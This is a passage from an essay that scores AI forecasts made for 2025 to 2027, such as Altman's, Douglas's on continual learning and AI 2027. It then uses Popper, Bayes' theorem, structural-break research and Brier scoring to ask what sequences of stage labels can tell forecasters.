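A Lean proof that holds up for even one previously unsolved problem among the hundreds from October would be enough for a new result, so Altman's forecast doesn't depend on the two famous problems. It is less clear whether the work counts as "insight". A proof of 17.4 million lines may show that something is true without helping anyone understand why, and because Alpoge took part, it is hard to say how much Claude figured out by itself. I would be surprised if Altman accepted either objection, though, and most readers in June 2025 would have counted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an insight.

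The date is less impressive than the achievement because, on a loose reading, the systems Altman expected in 2026 had arrived before he wrote about them. AlphaEvolve had found its multiplication method a month before he published his forecast, and an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, had produced new mathematical constructions in 2023. The problems solved in 2026 were different in difficulty, which Altman hadn't mentioned.

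### Continual learning in 2026

*Continual learning* means learning from new data or experience without retraining from scratch or losing old abilities. Today's models mostly can't do this after release, because companies freeze their weights. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is usually reading notes from a separate database.

The obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. New training adjusts the same weights that hold earlier knowledge, so it can damage what the model already knew. Hou and colleagues give the classical objective for a model that has learned *k* tasks one after another. It is to keep this sum low:

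$$\sum_{i\le k}\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i]$$

For each task *i*, the formula takes the expected error *L* on examples drawn from that task's data *D*, then adds these errors together. Keeping this total low is hard because the developer can no longer use all the earlier data. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong on its first task. After training on a second, it gets 10% wrong on the new task but 60% wrong on the first, for a total of 0.7. A more cautious update that left error rates of 15% and 20% would total 0.35, which is better even though the model learned the second task less well.

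Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data into the new training, or by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Hou and colleagues cite work in which models of up to 10 billion parameters learned new text with almost no loss on the old, helped by replaying a small amount of earlier data. Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. These results still fall short of a model that learns a job while doing it.

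Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that this would change in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. A gu-log blog post, *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), words the remark slightly differently and places it on the No Priors podcast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had also been hopeful, saying in the summer of 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked, but Dwarkesh Patel had argued that June that it would take longer than the next few years.

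Hopes also rested on Nested Learning, a method that Google published in November 2025. It gives a model some weights that change quickly, to take in new information, and others that change slowly, to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Google also didn't test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. Nested Learning's lead author also doubted that the work was enough.

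Continual learning was still an open problem in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel wrote about what would change "by the time continual learning works". He doesn't think written notes can substitute for it. In his example, a series of students each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next beginner. He argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become, because the skill has to build up in one brain.

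The strongest published result from the end of the year falls well short of that too. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights after receiving graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. The best edit raised its score on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Outsiders hadn't replicated the work.

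I would score Douglas's forecast as a miss on the public evidence, though Anthropic may have unreleased work that nobody outside can assess. Douglas could defend the forecast by defining continual learning more broadly. Hou and colleagues now count an agent's stored memories and reusable skills as places where learning can happen, as long as the changes persist. By that definition, agents that keep notes between sessions were already learning continually. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and expects bigger systems to eventually look the same as human learning without a special solution. He may be right, but Douglas evidently expected something new, and if keeping notes were enough, there would have been little left to solve in 2026.

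Raschka's entry for 2027 uses the same phrase to make a different claim. He expects developers to work more on continual learning, and he wrote that he saw no substantial breakthrough behind the talk in 2025. He could be right even if nobody solves the problem by the end of 2027. His prediction may even be late, since a survey of hundreds of methods suggests that researchers were already paying the subject a lot of attention in 2026.

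### Raschka's entry for 2026

Raschka meant two things by RLVR extensions. One was to reward good explanations as well as correct final answers, with a second language model judging the explanations. The other was to apply RLVR beyond mathematics and code. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had listed the first among its unsuccessful attempts in the R1 paper, but a later DeepSeek model for mathematics, released in November 2025, had made him more optimistic.

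Raschka also expected more inference-time scaling, and OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem is an extreme example of it. It is harder to tell from outside whether RLVR spread to other subjects, because the leading companies rarely publish their training methods. The entry is also easy to fulfill, since a forecast of "more" is nearly always right about something that is already growing. Raschka didn't settle on mid-training as the label for 2024 until the end of 2025, so his own verdict on 2026 could also come late.

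### How the entries due by December 2026 turned out

The criteria below are guesses at what each author would accept.

| Forecast | Criterion | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reasoners next | Solves problems like a person with a doctorate | Met in 2024, on one science test | OpenAI's results for o1-preview |
| OpenAI: then agents | Does useful work over many steps | Met for programming in 2025; not for several days unaided | METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research tasks |
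| OpenAI: then innovators | Helps with an invention | Met by 2025 | AlphaEvolve |
| Huang: physical AI has its "ChatGPT moment" | Robots spread as ChatGPT did | Not met; useful work in some factories | PYMNTS |
| Altman: agents in 2025 | Do real cognitive work, especially in code | Met, partly before he wrote | Release dates and METR's time horizons |
| Altman: novel insights in 2026 | Solve an open problem | Met if even one Lean proof holds up | Zvi on the Riemann hypothesis |
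| Raschka: RLVR extensions and inference-time scaling in 2026 | Developers do more of both | Probably met for scaling; unclear for RLVR | Alberto on the 10,000 agents |
| Douglas: continual learning in 2026 | A released model keeps learning on the job | Not met in public | Patel and The Rio Times |

Altman's entry for 2025 deserves little credit as a forecast, because he wrote in June that the year "has seen" agents arrive, four months after Anthropic released Claude Code. His January prediction that agents might join the workforce was riskier. The verbs in *The Gentle Singularity* also weaken as the dates get further away, from "has seen" to "will likely see" to "may see". That hedging is sensible, but it means a reader can't count a failure in 2027 against him.

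### Year-by-year scenarios with numbers

Some forecasters have described, year by year, what they expected to measure. Kokotajlo did this in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It has a section for each year from 2022 to 2026 and includes a period label, the "age of the AI assistant", which he thought would begin in 2026.

The label turned out reasonably well, but the detailed predictions are more informative. He wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's December 2023 model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. He expected AIs to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022, so he was about three years too cautious if that counts as expert play. He also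 expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile territories, but he gave no measure for that, so how far it has happened is debatable.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Its headings would fit easily into a label sequence. They include "Stumbling Agents" for mid-2025, "Coding Automation" for early 2026 and "AI Takes Some Jobs" for late 2026. Most reviewers could find some support for each, but the specific forecasts under the headings were easier to get wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 66% on OSWorld, passing the predicted mark about five months late.

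The authors graded their own predictions in early 2026. On the quantities they could measure, progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which a later grading raised to about 75%. The progress they had expected in 12 months therefore took about 18 months by the first estimate and 16 by the second. They judged most of their predictions without numbers to be roughly on schedule, which may be true, or may only show that such predictions are easier to satisfy. Self-grading is a weakness here as well, but the text has been public since April 2025, so others can redo the grading.

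This was possible because the forecasts specified a test, a score and a date. The OSWorld forecast also included two scores for comparison, 38% for OpenAI's Operator at the time and about 70% for a skilled person, so readers could see how large the predicted jump was. "The year of agents" has a date but no score, and OpenAI's levels have neither.

Numbers also make a wrong forecast useful, because readers can adjust it. In *AI 2027*, AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress keeps to 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 35 months, or March 2028. At 75%, it becomes late 2027. This correction is crude because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so an early delay would also delay the speed-up. Kokotajlo's own median at publication was already 2028, a year later than in the scenario. Still, people who planned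 around *AI 2027* can use the grades to revise their plans, while those who relied on Douglas's forecast learn only that continual learning didn't arrive in 2026.

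## How much a sequence of labels can tell a forecaster

Predicting the next label from a list of past ones assumes that the order of past stages is evidence about the next stage. The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and as a book in 1957. He used *historicism* to mean the belief that history follows laws of development that let people predict its course. His main target was Marx's theory of history, but the argument applies to any list of stages.

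### Popper's distinction between trends and laws

A law, in Popper's sense, holds whenever its conditions are met. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example of a kind of thread that always breaks under more than one pound. Someone who hangs two pounds from such a thread can deduce that it will break. A trend only describes what happened over one stretch of history. "The population grew for a century" may be true, but nothing about the next year follows from it.

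This difference limits what anyone can predict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, scientists typically make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". To get an unconditional forecast, they have to add a second premise:

$$\text{conditional prediction}+\text{evidence that the condition holds}=\text{unconditional forecast}$$

Astronomers can do this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper thought human society was none of these things.

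He also discussed successions of stages, such as those Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill believed they had found in history. Every step in a series can have a cause without any law covering the series as a whole. If wind shakes a tree and an apple falls, physics explains both events, but no law of nature requires apples to fall after wind. Similarly, pre-training made RLVR workable and RLVR helped agents recover from errors, but no law requires agents to come after reasoning models, or robots to come after agents.

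AI has also had only one history. Popper compares the historicist to someone who watches a single caterpillar and hopes to foresee the butterfly. Biologists can predict the change because they have watched many caterpillars. Several companies have moved from chatbots to reasoning models to agents, but they copied one another, so they don't count as independent cases.

Popper's last argument is that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, so they can't predict any history that depends on those discoveries. This still leaves room for some AI forecasts, because a forecaster can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, as Altman did when he predicted novel insights for 2026.

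*Historical Laws*, an early review of the book, asked who had ever held the view that Popper refuted. The question is fair here too, since few people who extend a label sequence claim to have found a law. Most would say only that the past order makes a particular next stage more likely, which Popper's argument doesn't refute.

### Trends with known conditions

Popper gave the best reply to his own argument when he accepted that trends exist and can be useful, and allowed for "explained trends", which last as long as the conditions behind them. In the passages Farnam Street reprints, he says we should hardly expect Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised people to look for conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear, and accused historicists of being unable to imagine any.

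A forecaster can apply this advice to training compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would use 125 times as much computation after three years. If chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, or about 2.7 times as much after three, the cost of the largest run would have to rise about 46-fold, for example from $500 million to $23 billion. The forecaster can check whether companies have the money, chips and electricity for such a run, and lower the projection if they don't.

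Single steps in a label sequence can have similar support. For example, one conditional prediction is that RLVR will make a model better at a type of problem if the model sometimes solves it and a program can check the answers. A developer who wants to apply this prediction to bookkeeping can test whether both conditions hold. But the list of labels adds nothing to the forecast.

### How far a list should change someone's mind

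A tidy list of past labels might still be some evidence that AI advances in real stages. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. If *S* is the hypothesis that real stages exist and *E* is the evidence, then

$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E\mid S)\,P(S)+P(E\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}$$

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that the stages are real. Reviewers who choose labels afterwards can nearly always produce a tidy list, so suppose they succeed with probability 0.95 if the stages are real and 0.90 if they aren't. Seeing a tidy list then raises the forecaster's probability only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 31%.

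Suppose a forecaster fixes three labels in advance, choosing each from five options, and all three turn out right. The probability of doing this by random guessing is (1/5)³, or 0.008. If the forecaster would succeed half the time when the stages are real, then a 30% prior belief that they are real rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.0056), or 96%.

That jump depends on assumed values of 0.3, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.5, which nobody has measured. The figure of 0.008 also requires five equally likely options, three independent guesses, judges who apply criteria fixed beforehand, and a single list. The last two rows of the table relax some of these assumptions.

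| How the list came about | Chance of a match if stages are real | Chance if they aren't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers chose the labels afterwards | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% |
| One forecaster fixed three labels in advance | 0.5 | 0.008 | 96% |
| The same, but knowledge of companies' plans makes each guess 60% likely to be right anyway | 0.5 | 0.216 | 50% |
| Fifty people published separate lists and readers remember the one that fit | About 1 | 0.33 | 56% |

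The row about companies' plans is closest to OpenAI's five levels, because OpenAI was already building the next level when it showed staff the list. Real advance lists also tend to have vague criteria, which make a chance match even more likely.

A forecaster who believes the stages are real can also still be wrong about the next one. Suppose a forecaster would get three labels right half the time if the stages are real. Each label then has a 79% chance of being right, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. If the stages aren't real, each has a 20% chance. The chance of naming the fourth label correctly is then 37.8% before seeing the retrospective list and 38.5% after seeing it. It is 77% after the forecaster has named three labels correctly in advance.

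### Why advance predictions count for more

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains special support from predicting a surprising result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought it did, while Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to argue that correct predictions are better evidence than accounts given afterwards. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another predicts all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Both expect heads on the last toss, but most people would trust only the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have a reliable method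 than to have been lucky, even if such methods are extremely rare.

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher also gives the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict several unknown elements, including one he called eka-silicon. Scientists took that prediction far more seriously after chemists found two of the others, gallium and scandium. These discoveries raised the number of elements supporting the table only slightly, to 64, so Maher concludes that scientists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them. Mendeleev also predicted that eka-silicon would have an atomic weight of 72. The element, now called germanium, was discovered in 1886 and has an atomic weight of 72.6.

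There are good objections to judging a hypothesis solely by whether it was proposed before the evidence was seen. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis. Colin Howson pointed out that evidence can support a hypothesis built from it. If a statistician draws many tickets from an urn and 40% are black, the draws are excellent evidence that about 40% of the tickets in the urn are black. This works because only one number, the proportion of black tickets, was unknown. A reviewer who chooses the boundaries, the theme and the evidence has much more freedom to make the labels fit.

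Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched the tosses then seems about as credible as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. A retrospective list with an equally obvious rule would therefore be informative. "Language models, reasoning models, agents" has no such rule, since Altman, Huang and Raschka each continued a similar list with a different entry.

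### One stage a year, one theme at a time

Annual reviews also make AI progress look evenly paced, which it may not be. Suppose important changes arrive at random, on average once a year. The probability of exactly one change in a given year is then 37%, of none 37%, and of two or more 26%. Three consecutive years with exactly one change each have a probability of about 5%. Reviewers who pick one label every December always produce that pattern, and a forecaster who extrapolates from it will expect the next stage within twelve months.

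An old theme can also look new when it is attached to a new year. Silvio Kutić, who runs the communications company Infobip, says in iAfrica's *Infobip Predicts AI Agents Will Take On More Customer Tasks In 2027* that "2027 will see AI move from conversation to action". OpenAI's Kevin Weil had promised nearly the same for 2025, and Shivam reported it as the trend of 2026. Infobip sells customer service software, so Kutić has a reason to expect agents in that field, but he gives no threshold that would distinguish 2027 from the two years before it.

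A list with one entry per year also hides developments that advance together. In *《福布斯》双周刊网站报道：2027年AI值得关注的五大趋势*, the Chinese journalist 刘 (Liu, 2026) summarises a Forbes article that has five themes for 2027: safety problems and public trust, synthetic content, robots, devices without screens, and new sources of energy. According to the article, their combination will matter more than a breakthrough in any one of them. If that is right, even the correct single label for 2027 would leave out most of what happens.

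Developments under one theme can also hold back those under another. One of Willison's headings for 2025 was about the growing unpopularity of data centres, and he cited more than 200 environmental groups that wanted to halt new ones in the United States. He had nearly left out the environment that year because he wasn't sure he had learned anything new about it. Local opposition could slow the growth in computing power that several AI methods need, though it hardly belongs in a sequence of those methods.

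### Measured trends and structural breaks

A forecast such as "the year of agents" doesn't specify a quantity, so nobody can calculate how far off it was. That calculation is possible when a forecaster extends a measured series. For example, an ECI score of 180 at the end of 2026 would be four points above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 166 to 176.

Putting a number on a trend also makes doubts about it testable. In December 2025 Willison wasn't convinced that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about seven hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On these rough figures, the old pattern didn't hold because progress was faster.

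The stated error of a measured trend normally reflects how far past results strayed from the trend, but not the chance that the trend will change. Economists call such a change a *structural break*. Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that sudden shifts in level cause many of the worst failures in economic forecasting.

*SynForecast* (2026) tests the effect of such a shift with artificial data. The researchers generated sets of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and made copies that differed only by one sudden jump, three times the typical variation in the series. They used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions.

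| Method | History it uses | Effect of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Naive | Repeats the most recent year | None, unless the jump falls within that year |
| AutoETS | Fits a smoothed trend to the whole history | A small loss of accuracy if the jump came at least six months earlier |
| NHITS, a neural network | The last 18 months | Almost none if the jump is older, but a large one if it falls inside those months |

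A short memory therefore helps once a break is well in the past but hurts just after it. The experiment covers jumps in level, whereas the suspected breaks in AI are mostly changes in pace, so the results apply to AI only roughly. All three methods also had some data from after the jump, which a forecaster doesn't have for a break that hasn't happened yet.

*Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) allows for breaks that are gradual or recurring as well as abrupt. It also describes a case in which the underlying relationship stays the same and the fitted line is still sound, but forecasts get worse because the results become noisier.

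A change of pace can also go unnoticed for months. If growth on the index had halved from 14 to seven points a year on 1 September 2026, the score at the end of the year would be about 2.3 points below the projection, well inside the interval. A year after the change, the gap would be seven points. Forecasts based on measurements can fail badly, but people can eventually find out when and by how much.

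### What happened when people planned around labels

The clearest documented case is Japan's Fifth Generation project. Engineers had long divided computers into generations, usually by whether they used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits or chips with very many components. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build the next generation. The new computers were to reason with logical rules, run many operations in parallel and eventually converse with people.

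The ministry spent more than ¥50 billion over about a decade. Its researchers built parallel machines that reasoned with logic, but by 1992 ordinary workstations had improved so much that few customers had reason to want specialised ones. The plan had also left little room for neural networks, which became popular again after 1986. The ministry made them a theme of its next large computing project, which began in 1992.

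Other governments funded programmes of their own after the label appeared. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, and the United States started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for DARPA's self-driving vehicle. The name "fifth generation" gave officials in both countries a specific competition to enter, but it wasn't the only reason for the spending, because they also feared Japanese industry in general after its success with cars and electronics.

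The effect of a name is easier to isolate in the stock market. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that switched to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether a company did most or hardly any of its business online.

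The case for a similar effect in robotics is weaker. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in a 2026 speech that robots could have their "ChatGPT moment" as early as 2027. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026), Unitree's shares had risen 16% in one day earlier that week and traded at 388 times annual earnings, about ten times the industry average. But the rise came before the speech, and investors may have had other reasons to buy. Unitree warned that the industry was at an early stage and that demand was uncertain.

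If investors do fund what a label predicts, the label also becomes weaker evidence of a natural stage. Investors who expect the year of robots pay for more robots, so a reviewer at the end of the year will find plenty of robotics work to report. In the Bayesian example, this raises the probability of a match given that no real stages exist.

### Turning a label into a forecast

AdExchanger's *10 Predictions For 2027, Knowing AI Could Upend Them All* (2026) includes some predictions that are much closer to being scorable than others. "Humans come roaring back" gives no test for whether it came true. The prediction that an AI-generated artist or character will land an eight-figure brand deal has an amount and a date, and needs only a probability and a rule for confirming the deal's value before someone can score it.

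The "ChatGPT moment" for robots needs a more precise definition. The head of ACE Robotics, another Chinese company, also expects a comparable breakthrough by the end of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *Роботам предрекли к концу 2027 года прорыв, сопоставимый с появлением ChatGPT* (2026). Wang defines the moment as the point when robots can adapt to most unfamiliar environments and complete most practical tasks from spoken or written instructions. There is no standard list of environments or tasks, so two honest judges could disagree about whether robots have reached that point.

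A more modest question is whether customers have begun to use humanoid robots mainly for practical work. The market research firm IDC counted more than 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Those figures make the following forecast possible:

| Part | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Humanoid robots in practical work, meaning any use outside those four categories, as IDC classifies them |
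| Indicator | Practical work as a share of the year's deployments worldwide |
| Threshold | More than 50% |
| Date | Calendar year 2027, using the first figures IDC publishes by 30 June 2028; the question is void if IDC publishes no comparable breakdown |
| Probability | 15% |

The probability is a judgement, and other forecasters may prefer a different one. The share was below 15% in 2025, so it would have to more than triple in two years. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply chains by 2028. But a probability of 15% is more sensible than 1%, because the market is so small that one order for 20,000 warehouse robots could exceed everything the industry shipped in 2025.

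Once the result is in, anyone can score the forecast with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-\text{outcome})^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the share exceeds 50% | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 15% |
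|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The last column shows why the rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 15% gets the best average score by saying 15%, and does worse by giving a higher or lower number. A single good score is weak evidence of skill, because someone who recklessly said 0% would beat the forecaster who said 15% whenever robots fell short. Averaging scores over many questions, and comparing forecasters on the same ones, reduces the role of luck.

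Asking about several thresholds also gives the missing error range. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that the share of practical work exceeds 25%, a 15% chance that it exceeds 50% and a 3% chance that it exceeds 75%. Those answers imply a 60% chance of a share no higher than 25%, a 25% chance of one between 25% and 50%, and a 15% chance of one above 50%.
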